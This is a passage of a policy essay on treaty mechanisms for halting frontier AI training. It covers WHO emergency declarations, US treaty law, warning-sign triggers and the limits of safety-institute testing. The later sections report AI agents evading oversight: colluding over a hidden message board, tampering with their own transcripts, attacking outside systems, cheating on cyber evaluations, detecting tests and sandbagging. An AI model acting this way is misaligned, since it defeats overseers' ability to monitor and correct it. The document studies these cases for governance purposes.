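How much risk to accept is a value judgement, and testers have no special standing to make it. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would let them make it anyway. Elected governments have a better claim because voters chose them to make such decisions and can remove them afterwards.

A halt would also be very expensive. Chatham House puts private AI investment in the United States at $110 billion, and expected Chinese investment in 2025 at $98 billion. The military consequences are harder to estimate. A government that stops training gives up a possible advantage over its rivals, and it may fall behind without knowing if one of them cheats. Only governments can compensate companies, change their defence plans, or demand something in return for stopping.

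Governments are also more likely to carry out a decision they made themselves. Outsiders cannot shut down an American or Chinese data centre without force, so a halt depends on national ministries, police and courts. A president who has publicly argued for a halt has a stake in making it work, while one who learns of it from a foreign official has an easy excuse to do little. This argument is weakened by the fact that every party already consented when it ratified the treaty. The argument matters only if governments stop acting on that general consent years later, when a particular halt becomes burdensome, which seems quite likely.

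The argument that elected governments should decide does not apply to China, which does not hold competitive national elections. For China, the case has to rest on the cost of a halt and the need for the government's consent.

### The problem of delay

The main objection is that governments will wait too long. A halt would immediately hurt particular companies and their investors, while politicians get little credit for preventing a disaster. According to Chatham House, many national governments were ill-prepared for the COVID-19 pandemic and slow to respond, and national interests overrode any shared sense of threat. Other crises have at least pushed governments to act afterwards, but after a loss of control over AI, it might be too late to act.

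One reply is that governments have to carry out the halt in any case. If an expert body announces a halt that governments reject, the delay comes after the announcement instead of before it, and the experts lose some credibility. Governments can also move fast when they already have the necessary powers. In the 2008 financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries arranged emergency loans, guarantees and bailouts, and Chatham House attributes their speed to concentrated authority and existing institutions.

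The bank rescues were an easier case, though, because all the major economies were losing money at the same time and a rescue helped each of them. The country leading in AI would lose the most from a halt, and its agreement matters most. The objection is therefore strong against a treaty that leaves governments entirely free to choose, but weaker if the treaty settles in advance what happens while they are still arguing.

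### Four ways to connect the finding to the halt

A treaty could join the scientists' finding to the duty to halt in at least four ways:

1. **Pure advice.** The scientists report, and governments do as they like.
2. **Act or explain.** Governments must either halt or publish their reasons for not halting. Britain has a rule of this kind for climate policy: a government that sets a carbon budget at a different level from the one its official advisers recommended must publish its reasons.
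3. **Halt unless voted down.** The duty takes effect after a set period unless governments vote to reject it. The World Trade Organization adopts the rulings of its dispute panels in much this way, unless a party appeals or every member agrees to reject them.
4. **Automatic activation.** The finding itself brings the duty into force. Something similar happens to the world's largest banks, which face closer supervision and must hold more capital once their score for systemic importance passes a threshold.

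With pure advice or a duty to explain, training continues while governments argue, but it stops if activation is automatic or takes a vote to prevent. For a danger that could arrive within months, this default probably matters more than who has the final say.

However, a strong link between the scientists' findings and a halt will lead governments to fight over who sits on the panel, because a finding could close down an industry. In a similar fight at the World Trade Organization, the United States objected to the appeals court's rulings but could not vote them down, so it blocked the appointment of new judges. By December 2019 the court had too few members to hear new cases.

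Chatham House recommends that emergency powers inside each country activate automatically when conditions the government set in advance are met. Officials could then demand data quickly and temporarily restrict AI operations, subject to the courts and to transparency rules. Automatic activation may look acceptable for these powers because they are much milder than a worldwide halt.

A treaty could make its automatic response similarly mild. A finding could automatically stop frontier training for, say, thirty days, after which the halt would continue unless governments voted to end it. A false alarm would then delay the companies by about a month. Governments would still decide whether to have a longer halt, but they could not avoid that decision by failing to meet.

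### How the World Health Organization declares emergencies

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, tests some of these ideas in the way it declares health emergencies. The International Health Regulations, a treaty binding almost every country, let its Director-General declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The event must be extraordinary, put other countries at risk through international spread, and potentially require a coordinated response. The Director-General makes the decision after hearing from a committee of outside experts. Governments do not vote on the declaration, but they remain largely free to choose how to respond. Under a halt treaty that worked this way, an international official would decide whether the conditions for a halt had been met, and governments would receive that decision as advice.

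The committee on the new coronavirus first met on 22 January 2020 and was divided. It was still divided when it met the next day, when China reported 557 confirmed cases, 17 of them fatal, and the virus was already spreading between people. Several members thought it too early to declare an emergency, given the "restrictive and binary nature" of the decision, according to the meeting statement from WHO (2020). Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Director-General, could have declared one anyway, but he told reporters that he was not doing so that day and pointed to the committee's division, as Healio's *WHO* (2020) reported.

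A week later the committee agreed that the outbreak met the criteria, and Tedros declared the emergency. By then China had 7,711 confirmed cases, almost fourteen times as many as a week earlier, and 18 other countries had a total of 83, according to WHO's *Statement on the second meeting* (2020). Wider testing may explain part of the rise. An earlier declaration would also probably not have changed much, since many governments responded slowly even after it came. But the delay arose among the experts and the official they advised, before any government had to act, so giving scientists the decision does not guarantee speed.

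The committee blamed the yes-or-no choice and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. A halt treaty could include intermediate levels from the start. An early warning might bring more inspections and a ban on larger training runs, with a full halt only at the top level. Scientists would find it easier to warn on incomplete evidence if a warning did not immediately trigger a full halt.

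The mpox outbreak of 2022 tested the procedure in the opposite direction. In June the committee advised against declaring an emergency, and Tedros followed its advice. By the time it met again on 21 July, countries had reported 14,533 cases and five deaths since January. The committee could not reach a consensus, but Tedros declared an emergency two days later. He told reporters that nine members had been against and six in favour, according to Dawn's *Monkeypox outbreak constitutes global health emergency*. The official report from WHO (2022) gives no vote count, but it records that 15 of the 16 members took part, which fits those numbers. This was the first time a Director-General had declared an emergency without the committee's endorsement, according to EATG's *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency* (2022).

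WHO's emergencies chief, Michael Ryan, denied that Tedros was going against the committee, since it had reached no consensus. That description is generous, because nine members opposed the declaration and six supported it. But giving one person the final say ended the deadlock within two days. Governments would be much less willing to accept this arrangement for an AI halt. They tolerate a Director-General who can overrule most of the experts partly because an emergency declaration obliges them to do so little. WHYY's *UN health agency chief declares monkeypox a global emergency* describes WHO as largely powerless to make countries act.

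The committee's arguments also show how hard it is to keep scientific advice separate from policy. Some members opposed a declaration because they thought the disease was mild and cases were levelling off in some countries. Others feared it would stigmatise gay men or create unnecessary demand for vaccines. Supporters hoped it would release money and boost political commitment. Stigma and money are consequences of declaring an emergency and are not evidence of how dangerous the outbreak was. Experts asked whether to halt AI training would probably also consider what a halt would mean for stock markets and China. A treaty should therefore require them to answer a narrower question, such as how likely loss of control is within a year if training continues, and to publish their reasoning and any dissent.

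The Regulations do require countries to explain themselves, but only when they do too much. A country that significantly interferes with international traffic, for example by refusing entry to travellers, must send WHO its public health reasons within 48 hours, and WHO may ask it to reconsider. In January 2020 the committee recommended no travel or trade restrictions, and the next day the United States announced that it would bar most foreign nationals who had recently been in China. A halt treaty would instead need to make governments explain why they had done less than the scientists' finding called for. The travel bans suggest that having to give reasons does not stop a government that has already decided what to do.

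### Who would supply the science

WHO can assemble a committee within days because it deals with a familiar kind of event. AI has no equivalent committee, but two international bodies assess the science, and both can be compared with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

The IPCC's scientists review published research, write reports of thousands of pages, and draft a short summary for policymakers. Delegates from up to 195 governments then go through the summary with the scientists, line by line, until no government objects to the wording. The scientists can refuse changes that contradict the full report. This process gives the summary unusual authority, because a government that has approved every sentence cannot easily dismiss it later. But the process is slow, and governments can remove what embarrasses them. In 2014 they went through a summary on reducing emissions and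 cut several charts that grouped countries' emissions by income.

Line-by-line approval would be a poor way to make the finding that triggers a halt under the treaty. A climate summary does not require any country to close its power stations the next day, but a sentence about AI could stop a country's laboratories. That country's delegates would have a strong reason to hold out for weaker wording, and the need for consensus would give them a veto. Line-by-line approval would work better at an earlier stage, when governments could use it to agree on the evidence scientists should look for and the questions they must answer. Scientists could then apply that list without further government approval.

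The *International AI Safety Report* is quicker and more independent than the IPCC. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, governments nominate advisers, and the experts who write it control the content. The second edition, published in February 2026, judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving at relevant ones, such as working autonomously, and at telling tests from real use. A few months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The attack was not a full loss of control, so it did not prove the report wrong, but an annual review of published research cannot keep up with a danger that grows this fast. The experts also have no right to examine a model still in training.

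The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader political base. The General Assembly created it in 2025 with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and report every year. Scholefield and colleagues cite Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis's advice that such a panel should cover AI's benefits as well as its risks, so that more countries take an interest. Covering both is sensible for building a shared understanding, but it would make the panel slower to warn of danger. The panel's mandate also excludes military AI, which a halt treaty would ideally cover. Chatham House says the UN lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep pace with the technology.

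In its present form, neither body could make the scientific finding that a halt treaty would require. They could help settle which warning signs matter, and governments that had taken part would find it harder to dispute those signs later. Making the finding would take a smaller standing committee, more like WHO's than like the IPCC, that could meet within days and see confidential test results. Its members would probably include people from the AI safety institutes.

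### What American law would allow

Even if a government wanted to be bound by such a committee's decisions, its constitution might not allow it. The closest American precedent concerns the pesticide methyl bromide. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, came to require rich countries to stop producing methyl bromide by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties would agree on at later meetings. In 2004 the parties allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes, of which up to 7,659 could be newly produced.

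The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the US Environmental Protection Agency, arguing that it had ignored conditions set by the treaty's parties, such as using up existing stocks first. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit rejected the claim in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). It held that the parties' later decisions were political commitments that American courts could not enforce as law.

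The judges worried that otherwise either Congress would have handed lawmaking power to an international body, or the parties could amend a treaty without the President's signature or the Senate's approval. They gave the example of a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, whose members later agree on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. Nobody would think this had changed American law. The court did not decide whether such a delegation is unconstitutional, because it read the Protocol and the Clean Air Act in a way that avoided the question.

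A halt treaty that required its members to stop training when a committee thought it necessary, and left the committee to decide what that meant, would closely resemble the fuel treaty. The court called the critical-use clause an "agreement to agree" and found that the later decisions filled gaps in the Protocol instead of interpreting it. A treaty that set out the duty to halt in full, and named the finding that triggers it, would have a stronger legal basis because the committee would be applying a rule that the Senate had already approved.

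Even then, an American court might not enforce the halt. In a separate opinion, Judge Harry Edwards left open whether the United States would be bound by an international tribunal whose rulings it had promised to obey. Two years later, in *Medellín v. Texas*, the Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice was not enforceable as domestic law without an act of Congress.

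Congress could solve much of the problem by legislating in advance. When it wrote the Montreal Protocol into the Clean Air Act, it defined the Protocol to include later "adjustments" adopted by the parties, which need no new ratification. A statute for a halt treaty could similarly require the President or the Commerce Secretary to order a halt once the committee made its finding. An American official would then be issuing the order under American law, which should reduce the constitutional risk, though the 2006 case did not involve such an arrangement.

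Congress may not want to give up that much control. After the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted the 2005 deadline for methyl bromide, Congress told the EPA to follow the schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998 and be no stricter. It could limit its commitment to a halt in the same way, or repeal the statute if a halt became unpopular. American courts would then follow the newer law, even if that put the United States in breach of the treaty.

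## The case for fixed triggers or no condition at all

Institutes, inspectors and governments can all hesitate when a finding would have serious consequences. Some people who fear losing control of AI would therefore rather not depend on anyone's judgement of a particular case. The treaty could instead specify measurable warning signs, so that the deciding authority only has to check whether they have appeared. Or it could drop the condition and require an immediate halt.

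### Wagman's warning signs

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact built on agreed warning signs. Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow who used to chair Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing, doubts that Washington and Beijing will soon agree on surveillance, military use or the values AI should serve. But neither gains from losing control of its own systems, so she argues that they should negotiate when to slow development rather than how fast it should go. Specified development steps would slow or pause once the agreed signs show a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards can keep up. Waiting for the capability itself could be too late, because a model that already evades control may also evade the people trying to stop it.

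Wagman gives five examples of such signs:

- rapid growth in how much AI research AI does by itself
- more skilful attempts to manipulate evaluations
- fast progress in abilities that could cause biological or cyber harm
- unusual growth in computing use
- ways of working that leave people with much less visibility into what autonomous systems do

Fixed triggers are attractive because governments would argue about the limits before they knew whose company would cross one first. Officials could later report a number without having to accuse a rival of recklessness. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues that reasonable but imperfect thresholds protect the public better than waiting for certainty with no standards. The legal scholar Jon Truby also wants crisis triggers agreed beforehand, within a UN-backed emergency plan that includes shutdown measures, according to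 the NUS Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*.

### How well the signs would work

Automated research is the sign closest to what people fear, and companies already publish figures on it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Almost any definition of rapid growth would cover this increase, so a treaty triggered by rapid growth might require a halt on its first day. If negotiators instead set a limit of, say, 50%, they would need a reason to think that 50% is dangerous and 40% is not. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that neither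 Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a value of its automation metrics that would trigger limits.

The figure would also be easy to game. Anthropic's 26% covers work in which AI does most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. A company near the limit could have its staff split the same requests into smaller ones and report the work as collaboration.

A less arbitrary limit could be tied to an intelligence explosion, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress that results from AI doing the research. Whether full automation would cause one depends partly on the returns to research effort, or *r*. Better AI enlarges the research workforce, but discoveries also get harder to make. If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the larger workforce and progress slows. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and above 1 it accelerates.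 Chan, Winter and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed at those levels and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation.

*r* makes a poor trigger. The estimates are very uncertain, and better ones need data on how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers. Even a perfect estimate would only indicate what full automation would lead to, not how near it is. The numbers are still useful for deciding how often to check the indicators. At ten times today's pace, a quarterly report would cover about two and a half years of progress at the current rate.

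Attempts to manipulate evaluations are harder to count, because a successful attempt produces a result that shows no problem. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work on cyber tests in isolation, but they coordinated over a makeshift message board. They also tried to tamper with their own transcripts, which an inspector would use to count such attempts. A falling count could mean that models are behaving better or hiding their attempts more effectively. This sign may therefore be most visible early on, while the attempts are still clumsy.

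*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial check, one of the 14 metrics it proposes. A company instructs an AI to sabotage research in a controlled setting, then measures how often its monitoring catches the sabotage. If monitoring catches only half of it, inspectors should not assume that a low count of real incidents is accurate. The experiment does not measure how often models would attempt sabotage unprompted, and it cannot fix the incentives. If the count triggers a halt, companies have a reason not to look for incidents, because the company that searches hardest will find the most.

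Tests for dangerous cyber and biological abilities already exist, but models outgrow them. Claude Opus 4.6 saturated all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations, according to Chan, Padarath and colleagues. Once a model gets nearly everything right, the test can't measure further improvement, and that is when a warning would matter most. Developers can also train a model on the test material, deliberately or by accident, which makes the score less informative.

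Computing power is by far the easiest to measure. Miotti points out that the largest AI data centres use as much electricity as small cities, and that the Federation of American Scientists mapped the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using free satellite images. An unusual increase in computing power is harder to interpret, since a company may just have more customers.

Drafters can anticipate some attempts at evasion. MIRI's *If Anyone Builds It* draft counts a training run's operations in two ways and uses the higher figure, so a developer cannot shrink the total by choosing a different number format. It sets a limit ten times lower for further training of an existing model, and forbids owners of small stocks of chips from rotating them among sites to evade monitoring.

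But no rule for counting compute helps if AI becomes much more capable without using more of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer architecture alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. The intelligence explosion that most concerns Chan, Winter and colleagues would come from better software alone, so measured compute might hardly change while it happened.

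Bodkin and colleagues offer a way to measure loss of human visibility, which sounds like the vaguest of the five triggers. In their "comprehension audits", an independent auditor picks a piece of research and questions the people responsible, who must explain it without help from AI. If they cannot, work on that piece stops until they can. The auditors would not expect them to explain a model's behavior beyond what the industry as a whole understands. The share of audits each company fails could serve as a gauge of lost visibility. Teams could rehearse their explanations, but could not easily do so for every project an auditor might pick.

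This sign could give early warning, since people may stop understanding their own systems well before anything goes wrong. It may already be visible. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who barely looks at raw code anymore. But a failed audit shows only that staff do not understand their work, which does not mean the work is about to escape control. Bodkin and colleagues propose a much narrower response than a worldwide halt. They would stop the affected work and, after repeated failures, suspend the unit's right to release its products.

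### The argument for halting now

MIRI doubts that any measurement or assessor would give enough warning. In a note to the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, it advises governments against taking smaller steps first and keeping the option to shut down AI research later. MIRI thinks the situation is already out of hand and is "not confident the situation will get much clearer before it's too late". The treaty text requires parties to avoid activities that materially advance toward superintelligence, because nobody knows when further progress would produce it. Any unauthorised development above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended.

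Scher and colleagues argue that the field cannot reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities, so a limit set just below the dangerous level may turn out to be above it. They also argue that stopping late is harder than stopping early. Before a dangerous model exists, governments only need to control training. Afterwards, they must also control every computer that could run the model, which requires much more invasive inspection. If the model can do AI research, it may find algorithms that make up for restrictions on chips. Chips also spread while governments wait, and those that come to see the military value of AI may build secret facilities.

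Miotti (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, arguing against waiting for another warning shot. ChatGPT's release in 2022 gives this argument some support. It alarmed many people and helped bring about the AI safety institutes but, as the newsletter The Option Space observes, it led to no binding international agreement.

Miotti also compares AI with Covid in *We are closer to AI extinction than we think*, published in The Spectator Australia. In February 2020, governments watched the number of cases, which was low, while epidemiologists watched how fast it was doubling. He thinks governments are repeating the mistake by watching today's cyberattacks instead of the speed of AI progress. The comparison is a good argument against complacency, but it does not clearly favour an immediate ban over a fixed trigger. The doubling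 rate was a reliable measure of the danger from Covid, and AI has no equivalent that experts agree on. The length of the tasks AI can complete alone is doubling every few months, as Miotti says, but a model that can work for a week may still be one that people can switch off.

The case for halting now is awkward because governments that cannot see the danger clearly enough to act on a trigger would still have to see it clearly enough to sign a ban. MIRI reasonably answers that a ban only requires them to believe the risk is too high, and Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction should be enough. A trigger requires them to agree on when the danger is near, which is harder. Two governments could both accept the 10% figure and still disagree for years about whether the next training run was the one to stop.

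### The replies of those who want a judge

People who want someone to judge each case can reply that fixed triggers go out of date. The Centre for Future Generations itself says that a compute threshold must be lowered periodically to stay effective, and somebody has to decide by how much. Someone judging each case can also respond to a danger that nobody listed in advance. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers were split on whether regulatory red lines were a good idea, though almost all favoured transparency. One objected that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk itself, a remark that Bodkin and colleagues quote.

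Definitions written for future AI systems can also cover existing ones. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that legislators in the United States and Britain had introduced bills to ban superintelligent AI by September 2026. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits Senator Sanders's bill would ban. A conditional treaty with the same flaw would trigger a halt at once, though supporters of an immediate halt might not mind. Governments that had signed it expecting to continue AI development would probably look for a way to leave it.

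The other reply is that states may accept a conditional duty when they would refuse an immediate one. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for MIRI's own ban is missing. When more than 70 British MPs and peers asked their government to back a ban in September 2026, it answered that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). But refusing a ban does not show that a government would sign a conditional treaty. A government might sign one because it expected the condition never to be met, and a vague trigger would make that expectation reasonable.

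### Someone still has to certify the reading

Suppose a treaty requires a halt when AI does more than half the research at any leading company. Somebody must check the company's records, decide how to count a project that people planned and AI carried out, and announce the result. The companies hold most of the evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that real-time indicators of rapid capability gains do not yet exist, and that the leading laboratories are best placed to measure early signs of automated research. Without an outside certifier, the companies facing the halt would themselves measure whether they had crossed the threshold.

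Readings are not always a clear yes or no either. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its own safety framework. If a treaty required a halt when a model *reached* that level, governments would be left arguing about whether "cannot rule out" was enough. A written threshold is also not much use unless someone has the job of applying it, and Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had since dismantled the team that assessed whether its models met such thresholds.

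Applying Wagman's rule also takes judgment, because it compares the growth of a capability with the progress of safeguards, and no instrument measures whether safeguards are keeping up. The five signs have to be interpreted together, too. Chan, Padarath and colleagues stress that no single metric is enough, and that greater use of AI in high-stakes decisions is more worrying if defects in its work are also rising. The treaty could use a formula, such as a halt when any three of the five signs pass their limits, but then a company could avoid a halt by concentrating on keeping three of them within their limits.

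Fixed triggers also need a rule for missing readings, or companies could avoid a halt by failing to report. Under the *If Anyone Builds It* draft's strict rule for chips, owners must switch them off if monitoring cannot give sufficient assurance that they are not being used for banned activities. This puts the burden of poor evidence on the owner, but the ISIA, the draft's proposed agency, would still decide what counts as sufficient. A halt with no trigger condition also requires judgement, because someone must eventually decide that it is safe to lift the ban. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for, among other things, a field of alignment research with years of proven success, and deciding whether the field has reached that point would itself take judgement.

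Fixed signs would still be worth having because they would narrow the certifier's discretion. An official who has to certify a number cannot easily cite stock markets as a reason to wait, and other governments can check the arithmetic if they have the data. The signs might work better to force a decision than to replace one. If any of them passed its limit, the deciding authority would have to meet within days, examine the models concerned and publish a finding by a fixed date. A badly chosen limit would then lead to an unnecessary meeting instead of an unnecessary halt, so negotiators could risk setting the limits low.

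## Whether the institutes could recognise approaching loss of control

Even a treaty with fixed triggers needs people who can examine a model and judge how close it is to escaping human control. The AI safety institutes would probably supply most of these people, whether the institutes decide on a halt themselves, lend staff to an international agency or advise governments. Their testers can already measure several of the abilities a model would need to escape, but they are much less able to tell whether the model would use those abilities.

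### What testers would have to measure

No single test can measure the risk of losing control of a model, so testers separately measure how well it can work alone for long periods, copy itself, do AI research, deceive or sabotage its supervisors, and recognise when it is being tested. They then judge how much risk these abilities pose together.

In a typical evaluation, testers give a model a task, some software tools and a "sandbox", a set of computers meant to isolate it from other systems. The model works as an agent, writing commands, reading the output and trying again until it finishes or reaches its computing limit. Testers run the same task many times, because a model that fails once may succeed on the next attempt. If the task has a clear right answer, a program scores the results. Otherwise, people or other AI models read the transcripts.

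Success on a test is good evidence that a model has an ability, at least in those conditions, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the testers may have given the model poor tools or stopped it too early. AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual caps on computing power changes which tasks agents can solve and how fast the most capable models appear to be improving. Testers can also miss an ability by running too few trials. A model that fails all 20 trials could still have a true success rate as high as 14% (at the usual 95% confidence level), and a company running thousands of copies could then see hundreds of successes.

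What a model can do also differs from what it tends to do. Testers can measure capability by telling a model to copy itself. Whether it would do so without instructions matters more for a halt treaty and is much harder to test.

### Working alone on long tasks

The best-known measure of autonomous work by AI models comes from METR, a private nonprofit that tests them. METR times skilled people on a large set of mainly software tasks, then gives models the same tasks. A model's success rate usually falls as tasks get longer. Its "time horizon" is the task length, measured in human working time, at which its success rate is 50%.

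The tasks behind the original figures mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and were no longer hard enough for the best models. METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. The horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

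Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did less well on tasks that call for judgement. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI research involves a lot of judgement, such as choosing which direction to pursue, so a model that writes excellent code may still direct research poorly. Testers who looked only at such a model's code would overestimate how close it was to improving itself unaided.

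The trend in these figures is more reliable than the figures themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis without assuming that the human completion times were exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 is a little over four months of progress, so measurement error alone could cause a treaty set to trigger at a particular horizon to do so four months early or late.

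Other checks also suggest caution about the exact numbers. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that correcting for noise in the human times might cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the true figure could be anywhere from nothing to 60%. The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

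A bigger objection is that real work is messier than test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on AI performance inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. This is a good reason to doubt that a model with a week-long benchmark horizon could replace an employee for a week. It is less reassuring about loss of control, because breaking into computers has a clear measure of success and so resembles the tasks models are best at.

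### Self-replication

The UK institute's RepliBench benchmark tests the skills a model needs to copy itself. It splits the job into stages, including getting money and computing power, copying the model onto the new machines and keeping access to them. The institute reports that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at the early stages but struggled with the later ones.

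AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) calls these tasks "simplified" self-replication. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI staff thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), from the law firm CMS, reports that staff had also seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

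That was a reasonable judgement about the models of 2025. At METR's current rate, though, the time horizon would have doubled about four times since those RepliBench results. Anyone deciding on a halt would need new scores for models still in training. They would also need to interpret a high score carefully, because a model that can copy itself onto a rented server is not yet beyond control if the server's operators can find and delete the copy.

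The network's members have little joint experience of judging whether loss of control is approaching, as a halt treaty would require. None of their three joint exercises tested self-replication, sabotage or AI research. The July 2025 exercise on agents came closest, but it covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, and AISI describes its purpose as improving test methods.

### Sabotage, cheating and an accident

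Testers study harmful tendencies by giving a model a chance to misbehave and watching what it does. In November 2025, AISI published such tests of three Claude models, one of them a pre-release version, and found no confirmed case of the models sabotaging AI safety research. In September 2026, however, the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

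The institute can detect some bad tendencies in simulations and compare them between models. It is harder to know whether a model that misbehaves in a simulation would do the same elsewhere, since it may misbehave only because the scenario looks like a game.

The clearest evidence came by accident in July 2026, when AISI staff gave agents a cybersecurity challenge with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. They ran it 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs (about 8%), according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. At the same average rate, testers who ran the challenge only ten times would have had a better than 40% chance of seeing no such action.

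The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems and contained the problem within about an hour. To its credit, the institute then published what had happened. It also paused its riskiest cyber evaluations while it tightened internet access and introduced real-time monitoring of its tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluation work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If a halt treaty had been in force, one of the world's best-equipped testers could not have run some of its most relevant tests for about two months, so the treaty would need a second institute able to take over.

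Cheating makes test scores harder to interpret, because a model that finds a shortcut to the answer seems better at the task than it is. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. In one case, a setup error had made the task impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because the automated monitor can miss cases. Testers also worry about models getting around rules, so a test that is a poor measure of a model's skill because the model cheated can still be good evidence of that danger.

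### Models that recognise tests

A clean result is much weaker evidence of safety if the model can tell it is being tested. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model would sabotage its supervisors given the opportunity, and that their test would catch such a model 80% of the time. A clean result would lower the chance to about 2%. Now suppose a dangerous model would recognise nine tests out of ten and behave well whenever it did. The test would catch it only 8% of the time, and a clean result would lower the chance from 10% to just over 9%, even though the transcripts might look exactly the same as in the first case.

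Repeating a test may not make a good result more reliable. Repetition helps when errors are random, but a model that recognises one test by its artificial file names will probably recognise the next fifty in the same way. A bad result is stronger evidence if the model attempts sabotage even when it can tell that people are watching. Testers still have to consider whether it was playing along with a scenario it could tell was fictional.

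Making tests more realistic is difficult. In April 2026, AISI described putting an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of the human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. This does not show that the agent behaved differently as a result. In December, however, the *AI safety* page of the news site AIAIAI.FYI carried a report that OpenAI's newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers.

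A model could also use this awareness to perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2025 the UK institute organised a game to find out whether auditors could catch it. One team prepared a set of models, some of which hid their abilities, and another team tried to pick those out. The institute compared ten detection methods, and the auditors could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. The auditors also had an advantage that testers of a new frontier model would lack, because they knew that some of the models might be hiding something.

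### What the UK institute claims for its tests

The UK institute admitted in 2024 that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Its present position is, if anything, more pessimistic. In November 2026 its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that they saw no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

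They also warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they were "highly uncertain" about this. Burnham read that passage to a parliamentary committee (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The letter shows that an institute's directors are willing to give a head of government bad news. But it would be far too vague to serve as a determination under a treaty, since the passages Burnham and the press quoted do not identify a specific model or estimate the probability of the danger.

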